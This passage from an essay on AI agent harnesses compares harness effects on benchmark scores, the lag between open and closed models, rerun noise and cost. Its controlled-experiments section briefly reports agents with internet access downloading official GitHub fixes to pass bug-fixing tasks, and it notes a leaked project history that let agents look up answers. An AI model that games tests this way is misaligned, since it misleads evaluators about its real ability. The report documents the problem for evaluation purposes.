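A harness is software, so a strong model can write one for a weaker model. Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried this in *AI4AI at Test-Time*, using questions about what characters in a story know, believe or intend. Psychologists call this kind of reasoning theory of mind. The researchers gave a builder model instructions, example code and 195 questions with their answers. The builder wrote a harness for GPT-5.4-mini, a small closed model from OpenAI, tested it on those questions and revised it. The researchers then scored the finished harness on 3,900 questions.

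The best harness raised average accuracy from 49% to 91%. That gain was not typical, but every builder set-up the researchers tried improved the score. Builders that used more reasoning effort produced better harnesses. Gemini-3.5-flash, the stronger model, gained less from the harnesses than GPT-5.4-mini did.

The improvement came mainly from moving work out of the model. The builders wrote ordinary code that solved parts of the questions, sorted questions by type and enforced a strict answer format. On one of the four benchmarks, the best harnesses reduced the task to fixed rules. Such a harness could be very useful to an office that processes thousands of similar forms. The result is weaker evidence that harnesses help with bug fixing, where tasks differ and may share no pattern for the code to exploit. The builders were all closed models, so the experiment does not show that someone with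 only open weights could do the same.

Meta-Harness, another 2026 system, automates the search further. Qian and colleagues describe it as searching over the code of possible harnesses, guided by earlier candidates, their scores and records of their runs. Guo and colleagues treat it as part of a wider move towards harnesses that software can revise and improve.

These methods need a reliable way to score drafts. Performance improved in Qian and colleagues' study, where the builders could test each draft on marked examples, and fell when agents wrote their own skill files without such a test.

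### Without a harness engineer

The programmer who rents K3 from a host with its full context window has little reason to worry about most of these parts. Her history will rarely overflow, and a strong model can probably manage with simple tools, although none of these experiments tested K3. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, found that swapping one complete harness for another changed about as many task outcomes as a rerun did. The harness matters more to someone running a small model on one graphics card, because it can determine whether a run produces anything at all. Several remedies for people with limited hardware are free, including Mingbird and the published rules for shortening a history.

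Testing which harness suits a particular model isn't necessarily expensive. At the prices Fan and colleagues used, running 50 tasks in each of two versions of their harness would cost about $9 with the smallest Nemotron and roughly $230 with the largest. That would be enough to notice that a missing tool lowers the score by 15 points, but not that a refinement raises it by three.

The harder requirement is a set of tasks with known answers. The programmer already has one because her project comes with tests. A hospital that wants an agent to sort referral letters would need staff to collect examples and mark the correct decisions. The staff could do this without knowing how to build a harness, and a strong model could then use the examples to build one for them.

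## Public leaderboards: same model, different harness, and open against closed

The component experiments changed one part of a harness at a time, mostly with open models. Leaderboards, the public tables that rank AI systems by benchmark score, cover more models and compare complete harnesses, including those of the leading closed laboratories. Many list the same model in several harnesses, and the differences between its scores give an estimate of how much the harness matters. Most estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed ones also come from leaderboards. Both estimates are easy to misread because the people who submit scores rarely design their submissions as controlled comparisons.

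### The same model in two harnesses

*The Harness Moves the Score* (Donahue, 2026) collects 64 cases in which one model attempted one benchmark in two harnesses. Most come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a Princeton University project that runs each model in several harnesses on the same computing set-up. The median difference between the two scores was 15.6 points, and 39% of the pairs differed by at least 20. The largest difference was 48 points. That was for OpenAI's o4-mini, on a low reasoning setting, which solved 6% of SWE-bench Verified Mini (50 tasks from the bug-fixing benchmark) in the leaderboard's general-purpose harness and 54% in SWE-agent, a harness for bug fixing.

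In 36 of these pairs, one harness was specialised for the benchmark and the other was generic, and the specialised one won 34 times. The median gap was 31 points on SWE-bench Verified Mini and 27 on GAIA, a test of web research. It was 10 on the full SWE-bench Verified and 8 on Online Mind2Web, a set of website tasks, where harness designs had already become similar. The programmer with K3 would be choosing among coding harnesses that can all read files, make edits and run tests, so the smaller figures are a better guide for her.

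Donahue also compared Claude models in Anthropic's Claude Code and in CORE-Agent, a Princeton harness, on CORE-Bench Hard, which has 45 tasks that require an agent to reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42.2% in CORE-Agent and 77.8% in Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 scored 37.8% and 62.2%, and Sonnet 4 scored 28.9% and 46.7%. Donahue takes this as evidence that a company gains from building both the model and the harness. But Claude Code might be the better harness for any model. Testing this would require running other companies' models in both harnesses to see whether they improve less, and Donahue has no such results.

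### What else is in a gap

For the pairs from SWE-bench's archive of submissions, Donahue took the lowest and highest score for each model. That method produces a gap even if all the harnesses are equally good. If ten equal harnesses ran the same model, and chance moved each score with a standard deviation of three points, the best and worst would differ by about nine points on average. Each of Donahue's scores is also a single snapshot, and on a benchmark of 45 tasks, one lucky success adds 2.2 points.

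Effort settings cause a different problem. Many models let the user set how much they reason before acting, and more reasoning usually costs more and often raises the score. Donahue left out pairs that differed only in effort, but a casual reader of a leaderboard may compare them. *How a Small Open Model Beat a Frontier LLM* (Sukhareva, 2026) compares Terminal-Bench 2.1 entries that used the same effort setting. GPT-5.5 scored 83.1% in OpenAI's Codex and 78.0% in Terminus 2, a third-party harness. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 68.9% in Claude Code and 66.1% in Terminus 2. These gaps of 5.1 and 2.8 points are far smaller than those on CORE-Bench Hard, but they also favour the companies' own harnesses.

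The test software can affect a score more than the choice of harness. Testers connect a harness to a benchmark with an adapter, which passes the task to the harness and collects the result. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026) compares two adapters for OpenClaw, a popular free harness, using the model GLM 5.1 from the Chinese company Z.ai in both cases. The minimal adapter required the model to write its changes as a patch, a text file that lists the altered lines in a strict format. The benchmark could not apply 69.1% of these patches, often because of small errors such as a wrong line number, and OpenClaw solved 19.3% of the 350 tasks. The full adapter let the model edit the files directly and then produced the patch itself. Fewer than 1.5% of the patches failed, and the score rose to 71.2%. This 52-point difference is larger than any harness gap in Donahue's collection.

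Zheng and colleagues found another fault in the test environments. For tasks in languages other than Python, the project's history still contained later changes, including the official fix, so an agent could look up the answer. After the team removed that history, Claude Opus 4.7 lost 8.0 points and the open-weight Kimi K2.6 lost 5.0. The leak had therefore slightly inflated the closed model's lead, although each figure comes from a single run.

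With these problems fixed, Zheng and colleagues ran seven harnesses three times with each of three models and averaged the results. The best and worst harnesses were still 24.3 points apart with Qwen 3.6-flash and 10.2 points apart with both GLM 5.1 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Hermes Agent, which is free, came first with all three models. The very small harness nanobot trailed it by 10.3 points with the Qwen model but by only 2.1 with DeepSeek's. By this measure, someone with the weights loses little by using a good free harness, but a careless choice can lower the score by ten points or more.

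### Every model in every harness

Running every model in every harness avoids the unequal pairings in Donahue's data. Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Harness-Bench*, with ten models and seven harnesses on 274 office and software tasks, such as cleaning sales data or updating a set of records. Scores run from 0 to 100, with partial credit for finished parts of a task. The table shows five of the models. GPT-5.6 Sol is closed and the other four have open weights.

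| Model | Lowest score | Highest score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 66.5 (Nanobot) | 73.1 (OpenClaw) | 6.6 |
| GLM-5.3 | 61.8 (Nanobot) | 70.3 (OpenCode) | 8.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 60.0 (Claude Code) | 69.5 (OpenCode) | 9.5 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 52.2 (Nanobot) | 59.6 (Hermes) | 7.4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 25.9 (Goose) | 65.1 (OpenCode) | 39.2 |

GLM-5.3 in OpenCode scored higher than OpenAI's stronger model in Nanobot. In their best harnesses, the two models were less than three points apart. K3 scored highest in a free harness that Moonshot did not write, although Moonshot's own was not among the seven tested. K3's cost also varied by harness, from about 31 cents a task in OpenClaw, where it scored 67.3, to about 56 cents in OpenCode, where it scored 69.5.

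A grid also makes it possible to measure how well a particular model and harness suit each other. If the two had separate effects that simply added up, the expected score for a pair would be

expected score = model's average + harness's average − overall average.

K3 averaged 66.0 across the seven harnesses, Claude Code averaged 65.9 across the ten models, and the overall average was 65.0, so K3 in Claude Code should have scored about 67. It scored 60.0, seven points lower. Qwen3.8-27B in Goose fell about 24 points short of its expected score. Yao and colleagues examined a sample of Qwen's runs and found that it had repeatedly tried to call a file-reading tool that Goose does not provide. The smallest Nemotron failed in much the same way when Fan and colleagues removed its usual tools.

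Apart from such breakdowns, matching the harness to the model helped only slightly. Yao and colleagues chose the best harness for each model on one set of tasks and tested those choices on others. Compared with using one good harness for every model, this raised the share of tasks completed in full by 2.5 to 2.7 points and changed the average score by at most 0.14. This is a fairer estimate than the gap between the best and worst harnesses, because the selection and the test used different tasks. But each combination ran only once, so some of the smaller differences in the grid are probably noise.

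Yao and colleagues also found that models with higher average scores varied less between harnesses (a rank correlation of −0.76). Donahue had found a slight trend in the other direction. Donahue's pairs included many mismatches between specialised and general tools and no model newer than October 2025, whereas Yao's grid used ten models from 2026 in general-purpose harnesses. Strong models may well need a specialised harness less than they used to, but ten models are too few to be sure.

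### Does the model or the harness matter more?

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on professional work that 250 experts in 55 fields contributed, such as simulating a plastic mould or transcribing orchestral music. An agent passed a task only if it earned full credit. GPT-5.5 passed between 19.1% and 24.0% of the public tasks across five harnesses, a range of 4.9 points. Fourteen models in one harness, OpenClaw, passed between 4.3% and 21.1%, a range of 16.8 points. The team concluded that the choice of model accounts for about three times as much variation as the choice among well-engineered harnesses.

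Their results for other models are less consistent. GPT-5.4, OpenAI's previous model, passed 20.5% of tasks in OpenClaw and only 7.2% in OpenAI's own Codex. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 13.2% in Claude Code, 18.4% in a simplified version of OpenClaw that the team wrote, and 20.4% in Cursor, a commercial coding tool. But on the Linux tasks, the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 16.7% in Claude Code, compared with 9.0% to 13.3% in four other harnesses. A laboratory's own harness is therefore not reliably the best one for its models. That is good news for holders of open weights, who would otherwise face rivals with an advantage that could not be downloaded.

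By contrast, *How good is your harness?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, found that picking the best harness gained about as much on Terminal-Bench 2.0 as picking the best model. It used a statistical method to separate the two effects, and also found that some harnesses suit some models better than others.

In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), Zhang, Xu and colleagues argue that the harness often matters more than the model on long tasks. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder bug-fixing benchmark, six leading models scored within 4.9 points of one another in a standard harness. Moving Claude Opus 4.5 from that harness to Claude Code added 9.5 points. Zhang and colleagues limit their claim to models of similar ability, but such models differ little by definition.

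These conclusions conflict partly because each depends on which models and harnesses the researchers included. Adding weaker models makes the choice of model look more important, as adding cruder harnesses does for the choice of harness. Neither ratio measures how much a particular user stands to lose. The programmer can switch between free harnesses in an afternoon, so she should care about the difference between a sensible free choice and the best harness she cannot have. Free harnesses were at or near the top in the grids of Zheng and colleagues and of Yao and colleagues.

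### Developers' scores and independent ones

Developers usually publish scores from the set-up that suits their model best. Moonshot reported 88.3 for K3 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 in its own Kimi Code harness at the highest effort setting. Sukhareva reports that Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models independently, got 85.0 in its own harness. The 3.3-point difference equals about three of the benchmark's 89 tasks. It could come from the harness, the hosting service, the settings or chance. Whatever the cause, someone using K3 outside Moonshot's harness loses little on this test.

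Sukhareva also describes a more serious case from the support forum for Alibaba's Qwen models. A developer tried to reproduce a published score of 53.5% on SWE-bench Pro and got about 28% with an agent that had only a command line. Adding a tool for replacing text in files raised the score to 50.7%, within the margin of error of the published figure. Many free harnesses include such a tool, but a user who did not know that its absence caused the low score might have concluded that the model was bad or that Alibaba had exaggerated.

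### How many months behind?

Estimates of the lag between open and closed models usually take the best open model on a given date and find when closed models first reached the same level. Epoch AI did this for every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, using an index that combines many benchmarks. Because the index is uncertain, Epoch AI counted an open model as having caught up unless the closed one was significantly better, which gave an average lag of four months. If the open model had to have the higher estimated score, the average would be six months.

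The measured lag also depends on the date of measurement. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open model had appeared. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at release, DeepSeek-R1 130 and Kimi K3 95. Amazon's Ergo, the best open-weight model from an American company, was 175 days behind when it came out on 1 December.

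Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated that open models lagged closed ones by about 4.4 months in the length of tasks they could complete. It used data from METR, an organisation that measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. The length of tasks closed models could complete had been doubling every 5.5 months, so they could handle tasks about 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long as open models could.

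In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) measured how long open models took to match the first important closed model of each period. Open models took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's o1-preview, which began the reasoning period. In the more recent agent period, they took 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5 and 6 months to match GPT-5.2. The researchers conclude that the catch-up time halves with each period, but they have only three periods and chose the starting models themselves. By contrast, Epoch AI's estimate of the average lag rose from three months in 2023–2025 to four in early 2026.

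| Source | Date | Basis | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | January–May 2026 | Many benchmarks combined | 4 months, or 6 by a stricter rule |
| Cloutier and colleagues | August 2026 | Four agent benchmarks | 4.8 to 6 months to match the first leading agents |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of tasks completed | 4.4 months |
| Raschka | 3 December 2026 | Artificial Analysis's Progress Index | 93 days; 177 for the best American model |

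Open-weight models lag further behind in hacking. The best of them on Epoch AI's cyber index is GLM-5.3, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. A model can also rank very differently on different indexes. Cloutier and colleagues gave K3 a higher combined score than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, but on the index Raschka used, K3 only matched the closed models of the spring.

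### What the lag includes

These figures all depend on the harness, the host and the settings as well as the weights. The lag leaves out any advantage a closed laboratory gets from its own harness if testers run every model in the same plain one, but includes it if they accept each laboratory's best result. Mozilla notes, for example, that Artificial Analysis scored Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol as deployed systems, with fallbacks, rather than as single models. A faulty host for an open model can also make the lag look longer than it is.

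A weights holder with fewer resources could fall further behind than these figures imply if it chose the wrong harness. In *Agents' Last Exam*, GPT-5.5 in its weakest harness passed fewer tasks than GPT-5.4 did in OpenClaw, so a poor harness cancelled the improvement from one model to the next.

Epoch AI gives two reasons why its own estimate may be too short. Closed laboratories do not always release their most capable models, and open models tend to do worse on benchmarks with private questions. The second is likely because developers of open models put more effort into raising scores on public tests. They can do this without copying any answers, by training a model on many practice tasks that resemble the benchmark.

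Nathan Lambert makes a broader version of this argument in his newsletter Interconnects, in *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026). He thinks closed models are more robust and useful than open models with similar scores, because they have qualities that benchmarks don't measure. He expects the difference to grow as closed labs learn from the people who use their agents. Cloutier and colleagues similarly report that staff in their own office still prefer Fable 5 to K3 for daily work. They attribute this partly to products such as Claude Code, but mainly to the limits of benchmarks.

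There is some evidence on both sides. On *AgencyBench* (2026), a set of 138 long tasks, closed models averaged 48.4% and open models 32.1%. But these averages depend on which models were included, and the comparison doesn't match models with similar scores elsewhere. *Agents' Last Exam* allows one such comparison, between the open Kimi K2.6 and the closed Claude Sonnet 4.6, which score 151.6 and 152.6 on Epoch AI's index. In the same harness, they passed 9.2% and 9.9% of the professional tasks. The open model did about as well as its index score suggested, although one pair proves little and Lambert's point concerns qualities that no benchmark measures.

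Lambert expects closed models to win where one person keeps bringing new problems, as an office worker with an AI assistant does, and open models to spread in repetitive automation. He has also written in Interconnects that the best closed models keep open ones in "perpetual catch-up" by making more valuable tasks possible. On this view, once an open model can sort a hospital's referral letters, the hospital loses little by using it, even if closed models are a few months ahead. A programmer, whose next bug may be unlike the last, has more reason to care about the gap.

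## Controlled experiments: swapping the harness and repeating the run

Most leaderboard gaps between harnesses are based on a single run of each. An agent that fixes a bug in one run may fail in the next with the same model, harness and settings, because the software normally picks each token with some randomness, and one different early step can change the rest of the attempt. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, whose result Liu and Han cite, ran one unchanged set-up ten times on SWE-bench Verified and got scores up to 6 points apart. A five-point gap between two harnesses therefore means little without knowing how much each score varies from run to run.

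### The rerun as a yardstick

Liu and Han ran seven models, from two open-weight Qwen models to the closed Claude Opus 5.5, in each of three harnesses: the minimal mini-SWE-agent, the free and full-featured OpenCode, and Anthropic's Claude Code. They used each harness as its maker ships it, then repeated many of the runs with nothing changed.

The main tasks came from SWE-bench Verified. One set contained the 45 tasks that human annotators had rated hardest, at more than an hour of work each. A larger set contained another 447, of which the researchers could score 445. The agents worked without internet access. In early runs with internet access, agents using the DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the official fix from GitHub in 312 of 439 attempts. Those attempts passed 96% of the time, compared with 71% for attempts that never went online. Liu and Han discarded all of these results.

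The table shows how many of the 45 hard tasks each combination solved. Several numbers in one cell are repeated runs.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 15, 13 | 11, 11 | 11, 10 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 17, 18 | 17, 14 | 19, 20 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 22 | 19 | 21, 23 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 20, 18 | 18, 18 | 22, 19 |
| HY4-Preview | 26, 24 | 21, 24 | 23, 24 |
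| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 21, 20 | 27, 27 | 24, 23 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 37 | 38 | 36, 37, 36 |

Each harness scored best with some of the models. With HY4-Preview, mini-SWE-agent solved five more tasks than OpenCode in the first run, an apparent advantage of 11 points. In the second run, all three harnesses solved 24 tasks. Averaged over the seven models, the harnesses' scores were within 1.5 points of one another.

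Liu and Han also counted how many individual tasks changed outcome between two runs. If *b* tasks succeed only in the first run and *c* only in the second, out of *n* tasks, then

flip rate = (*b* + *c*) / *n*.

On the hard tasks, the median flip rate was 13% for a rerun, 13% for a harness swap and 26% for a change of model. Total scores move less than this because flips in opposite directions cancel.

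The agents' behaviour followed the same pattern. Liu and Han compared the sets of files edited in two attempts at the same task, with identical sets scoring 1. Reruns scored 0.80, harness swaps 0.79 and model swaps 0.74. They also looked for tasks that suited a particular harness. In 12 cases with the two Qwen models, exactly one of a pair of harnesses succeeded at a task in each of the two rounds of runs. It was the same harness both times in only five of those cases, about what chance would give.

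### Why 45 tasks cannot settle a 13-point difference

Suppose one harness solves six more of the 45 hard tasks than another, a lead of 13 percentage points. Tasks that both solve or both miss don't show which harness is better, so a fair test uses only the tasks on which they disagree. At the typical flip rate, there are about six such tasks.

If the two harnesses are equally good, each task that only one of them solves is equally likely to favor either. The chance that six such tasks all favor the same harness is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or 3.1%, which meets the usual 5% standard for statistical significance. With five tasks the chance is 6.3%, which does not. A six-task lead can also come from seven tasks favoring one harness and one favoring the other. The chance of a split at least that uneven is 18/256, or 7.0%, so the same lead is no longer significant.

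Liu and Han calculate that a real 13-point difference would be statistically significant on 45 tasks only about half the time. At this flip rate, even the largest difference would fall short of the 80% chance of significance that researchers usually aim for.

The larger set is much better. With 445 tasks there are about 62 disagreements, and their net result varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 8 tasks, or 1.8 points. A true difference must be about 2.8 standard deviations, or 5 points, to be detected four times in five. Some published harness gains are smaller than that.

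Four of the models ran on the larger set, which gave twelve comparisons, each of two harnesses with the same model. In eight of them, the data ruled out a difference of more than 5 points in either direction. Between Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent, the most elaborate and the simplest of the three harnesses, the average difference across the four models was 0.2 points, and the data ruled out an average above 2.

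A single run can be misleading, even with 445 tasks. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of one another in the first run. In the second, mini-SWE-agent trailed OpenCode by 3.4 points, a statistically significant gap. Over both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and not statistically significant.

### When the harness did matter

Two differences exceeded the noise, and both involved OpenCode. With Qwen3.8-27B on the larger set, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two harnesses. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard tasks, it scored 14 points above mini-SWE-agent.

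The likely cause of the first result is a limit on the length of a single response, about 32,000 tokens in OpenCode. Qwen3.8-27B sometimes reached the limit in the middle of its reasoning. Claude Code cut off responses in 52 attempts and nearly always sent the model a message telling it to continue. OpenCode doesn't send such a message, so 34 of its attempts ended there. All but one of them failed, and in 32 the agent had not changed any files.

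Liu and Han tried two repairs. First, they reran 41 of the failed tasks with Claude Code's continuation message added to OpenCode. The success rate was 63.4%, compared with 58.5% for unchanged OpenCode, a difference small enough that chance could explain it. Because unchanged OpenCode solved more than half of these tasks when rerun, part of its original deficit was probably bad luck. Second, they raised the token limit to about 131,000 on the affected tasks. Successes rose from 86 to 99 of 146 attempts, which is suggestive but also not statistically significant.

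OpenCode's 14-point lead with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash appeared in two separate runs, which makes a chance result less likely. But it is the largest of 21 comparisons on the hard tasks, and repeating the same 45 tasks cannot show whether the lead extends to other tasks. On the larger set, the two harnesses were less than 2 points apart.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) gives the programmer who downloaded Kimi K3 more direct evidence. The team repaired a public bug-fixing benchmark, removed its faulty tasks and tested three open-weight models in three free harnesses on the remaining 642 tasks.

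| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

K3's scores differ by at most 1.7 points, GLM-5.3's by about one and Inkling's by 7.5. Dan and colleagues estimated that the task accounted for 32% of the variation between success and failure, the model for 2.7% and the harness for 0.3%. Most of the remainder is variation between runs, but because each combination was attempted only once, the remainder also includes any tendency of a model or harness to suit particular tasks.

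The 0.3% is easy to misread, because a difference that matters to a user can be a tiny share of the variance. Inkling's three success rates average 88.5%, span 7.5 points and have a variance of about 0.001. A pass-or-fail result with that average has a variance of 0.885 × 0.115, or about 0.10, so the spread accounts for only about 1% of the variation in Inkling's results. The model's share is small for a similar reason, since all three models solve most of the tasks.

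### What a harness does to the bill

Costs varied more than scores across harnesses. With GLM-5.3-Flash, a solved task cost Liu and Han 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode, and an average attempt cost 3 to 4 times as much in the most expensive harness as in the cheapest. With Claude Opus 5.5, the cost per attempt differed by only 8% between harnesses.

The cost of a run depends on the instructions and tool descriptions sent with every call, how much history the harness keeps, and how many steps the model takes. Claude Code's opening text is about 16,600 tokens, OpenCode's 7,000 and mini-SWE-agent's 800. But the harness with the shortest opening text is not always the cheapest. DeepSeek-V4-Flash took 141 steps per task in mini-SWE-agent and 104 in Claude Code, and because each step resends the growing history, mini-SWE-agent used the most tokens.

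K3's token use also varies with the harness. According to Dan and colleagues, it used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-SWE-agent. The programmer could halve her token use per solved task by choosing Pi and accepting a success rate 1.5 points lower.

*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) compared two models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5, in the free harnesses Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands on 50 command-line tasks. Success rates differed by 0 to 8 percentage points between harnesses, about as much as they could differ between reruns of the same setup. Tokens per solved task differed by a factor of about 40, from 28,000 in Goose to 1.15 million in OpenCode with the Qwen model.

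The factor of 40 probably overstates the real difference. Goose's total averages roughly 750 tokens per turn, which seems too low for a harness that resends the history each time. Even mini-SWE-agent's short opening text is longer than that. Goose reported only a single total, while the figures for the other two included cached tokens, which are repeated input that the provider has already processed and bills at a discount. Vats and Golev list token accounting among the possible causes of the gap. Costs would differ less than token counts in any case. DeepSeek charged Liu and Han about 3% of the normal input price for cached tokens, and the provider of GLM-5.3-Flash charged 29%.

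The failures in Vats and Golev's runs may matter more to a user than the token counts. Goose mostly stopped without an answer when it was stuck. OpenHands submitted plausible but wrong solutions in 14 of its 100 attempts, and someone has to take the time to find the mistake in each one.

### Larger effects elsewhere

Other controlled experiments found much bigger differences. For *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) published the hypotheses and design before collecting any data, so they could not be changed to fit the results. The experiment tested five closed models in three harnesses on 139 questions that require web research and file reading, with three attempts at each. The first harness was a simple loop of reasoning and tool calls, the second divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater, and the third had the model write a full plan before acting. On the harder questions,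 Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% in the simple loop and 84% with the planner, actor and rater.

The 28-point gap is hard to interpret for two reasons. First, the simple loop came with a web browser, while the other two harnesses had a search tool and a text editor, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the loop's design from that of the tools. Second, a fault in Anthropic's service ended many attempts in the two more elaborate harnesses. The 28-point figure excludes those attempts, and counting them as failures reduces the gap to 14 points. The true gap is probably in between, because the fault occurred when the model fetched web pages, so the affected attempts were not a random sample.

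Starace also ran every model with reasoning switched off to save money. A harness that makes the model write a plan may replace some of that reasoning. Consistent with this, when Liu and Han switched off reasoning in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, its score on the hard tasks fell by 11 points in mini-SWE-agent but did not fall in Claude Code or OpenCode. The more elaborate harnesses may therefore matter more when a model reasons less, and many harness experiments turn reasoning off.

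Harnesses have even larger effects on long inputs, in both directions. In *LongHarness Bench*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave models inputs such as 700 memos, 15 of which contradict what others establish, and asked for exactly those 15. With no harness, the closed GPT-5.6 Sol read all the memos at once and got 44% of these problems right. In mini-SWE-agent, it collected the facts into a table, wrote a short program to check them against one another, and got every problem right at half the cost. In OpenCode, it often reread the memos in pieces and got 10% right. On another task, finding the programs that behave identically in a collection of 200, OpenCode lowered the same model's score from 44% to zero.

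A model can therefore do worse with a harness than without one. Performance improved when the method suited the problem, but the same tools did not always lead to a suitable method. On LongBench-v2, an older test of long documents, all five set-ups that Pham and colleagues tried with this model scored between 60% and 68%.

How a harness handles errors can also have large effects. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared 22 combinations of model and harness on each of three sets of terminal and office tasks. Kimi K3 attempted one image-editing task in two harnesses, and in both it issued a command that waited forever for input. The shell in the free harness Pi has no default time limit, so the command hung until the task's deadline and K3 never received an error. The other harness, which the team assembled from the openJiuwen toolkit, stopped the command after 300 seconds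 and reported the timeout. K3 then identified its mistake and completed the task. Another harness, OpenHands, ended 48 of K3's runs after the model had repeated the same malformed edit request several times.

Claude Opus 5 solved 36 of the 63 tasks in the hardest set when run in OpenHands and 19 when run in Pi. Li and colleagues ran each combination only once, but chance is unlikely to explain a 17-task gap. The smaller gaps they found, of four or five tasks, could easily disappear in a rerun.

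Office work shows a milder version of the same pattern. *The Harness Is the Model* (Huyut, 2026) tested four open-weight models on 156 simulated bank requests, such as refunds and loan withdrawals, with rules adapted from European law. Averaged over the models, the share of cases handled correctly ranged from 87.3% to 92.1% across five harnesses. One Qwen model scored 82.1% when it had to search for the bank's rules and 93.6% when a second copy of the model reviewed each action before it took effect. For DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the choice of harness made no detectable difference. The models often made mistakes on rules that required counting days, and no harness helped much with these.

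These results suggest why bug-fixing experiments find so little difference between harnesses. Developers train models heavily on this kind of work, production harnesses have similar basic tools, and the project's files rarely overflow a large context window. When Liu and Han used a window of 131,000 tokens, Qwen3.8-27B overflowed it in mini-SWE-agent on 11 of the 45 hard tasks, but the other harnesses solved only three of those. The choice of harness can matter much more when research-style harnesses have unequal tools, when tasks are unfamiliar, or when the window is as small as 20,000 or 30,000 tokens.

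### Do weaker models gain more?

Pham and colleagues report that weaker models tend to gain the most from a good harness. If so, free harnesses would help most where open models are behind. The table gives each model's average score on their four long-input tasks, without a harness and with its best one, and the estimated cost per problem with that harness.

| Model | No harness | Best harness | Gain | Cost per problem |
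|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.0% | 68.0% | 8.0 | $0.82 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 10.0% | 25.0% | 15.0 | $0.55 |
| GLM-5.3 | 9.5% | 42.5% | 33.0 | $3.00 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.0% | 38.5% | 38.5 | $7.06 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.0% | 1.5% | 1.5 | $5.65 |

GLM-5.3 started 50 points behind GPT-5.6 Sol and finished 25 behind. That is real progress, though a model that starts near zero has far more room to improve. Kimi K2.6 started at zero and did not improve. The gains were also expensive. At the prices Pham and colleagues used, Qwen3.8-27B cost more than eight times as much per problem as GPT-5.6 Sol and solved a little over half as many.

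The evidence in *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) depends on the task. The study covered ten Qwen and DeepSeek models, each run in mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode with reasoning switched off. On 300 bug-fixing tasks, OpenCode's advantage shrank from about 6 points with the weakest Qwen model to 2.7 with the strongest. Among the DeepSeek models, the weakest gained little from OpenCode, the middle ones gained more, and the strongest scored almost the same in both harnesses. Each combination was run only once, and differences of this size on 300 tasks are close to what reruns produce, so the narrowing among the Qwen models is weak evidence.

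The pattern reversed on two benchmarks of more open-ended work, one in which agents rebuilt a whole program from scratch and another in which they did varied jobs in existing projects. Only the stronger models did consistently better in OpenCode. Hu and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain level of ability before it can make use of a complicated harness.

Starace had predicted that more capable models would gain less from a better harness. Among the three Claude models, the prediction held on the easier questions, where the gap between the best and worst harness was 25 points for the weakest model and 3 for the strongest. On the harder questions, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, and the strongest model had the largest. These figures again exclude attempts ended by the service fault.

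Whether a harness helps a weaker model more than a stronger one seems to depend on how difficult the tasks are. If the stronger model already solves most of them, a harness adds little for it, and the weaker model benefits more. If the tasks are hard even for the stronger model, it may be the one that can use the extra tools and structure.

This means a better harness does little to close the gap between open and closed models on the most demanding work. It may narrow the gap on routine work, but customers of closed models have good harnesses too. A fair comparison gives each model its best set-up, and under those conditions GLM-5.3 still trailed GPT-5.6 Sol by 25 points on the long-input tasks.

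### Is a proprietary harness an advantage?

A closed laboratory's harness should work best with the laboratory's own model. Liu and Han ran Claude Opus 5.5 in all three harnesses through Anthropic's interface. On the 391 tasks of the larger set that all three completed, it solved 95.1% in Claude Code, 93.4% in OpenCode and 93.1% in mini-SWE-agent. Claude Code's lead of about 2 points was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and the data were consistent with a lead of 0 to 4 points. On the 45 hard tasks, Claude Code had no lead.

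Li and colleagues found that a company's own harness was not always the best one for its model. Claude Opus 5 did best in Claude Code on two of their three sets of tasks, by 3.5 and 1.1 points, but on the hardest set it scored 7.9 points higher in the free OpenHands harness. OpenAI's Codex was never the best harness for GPT-6 Astra. Liu and Han tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash in DeepSeek's own harness, where it solved 21 of the 45 hard tasks, within the range of the other three harnesses.

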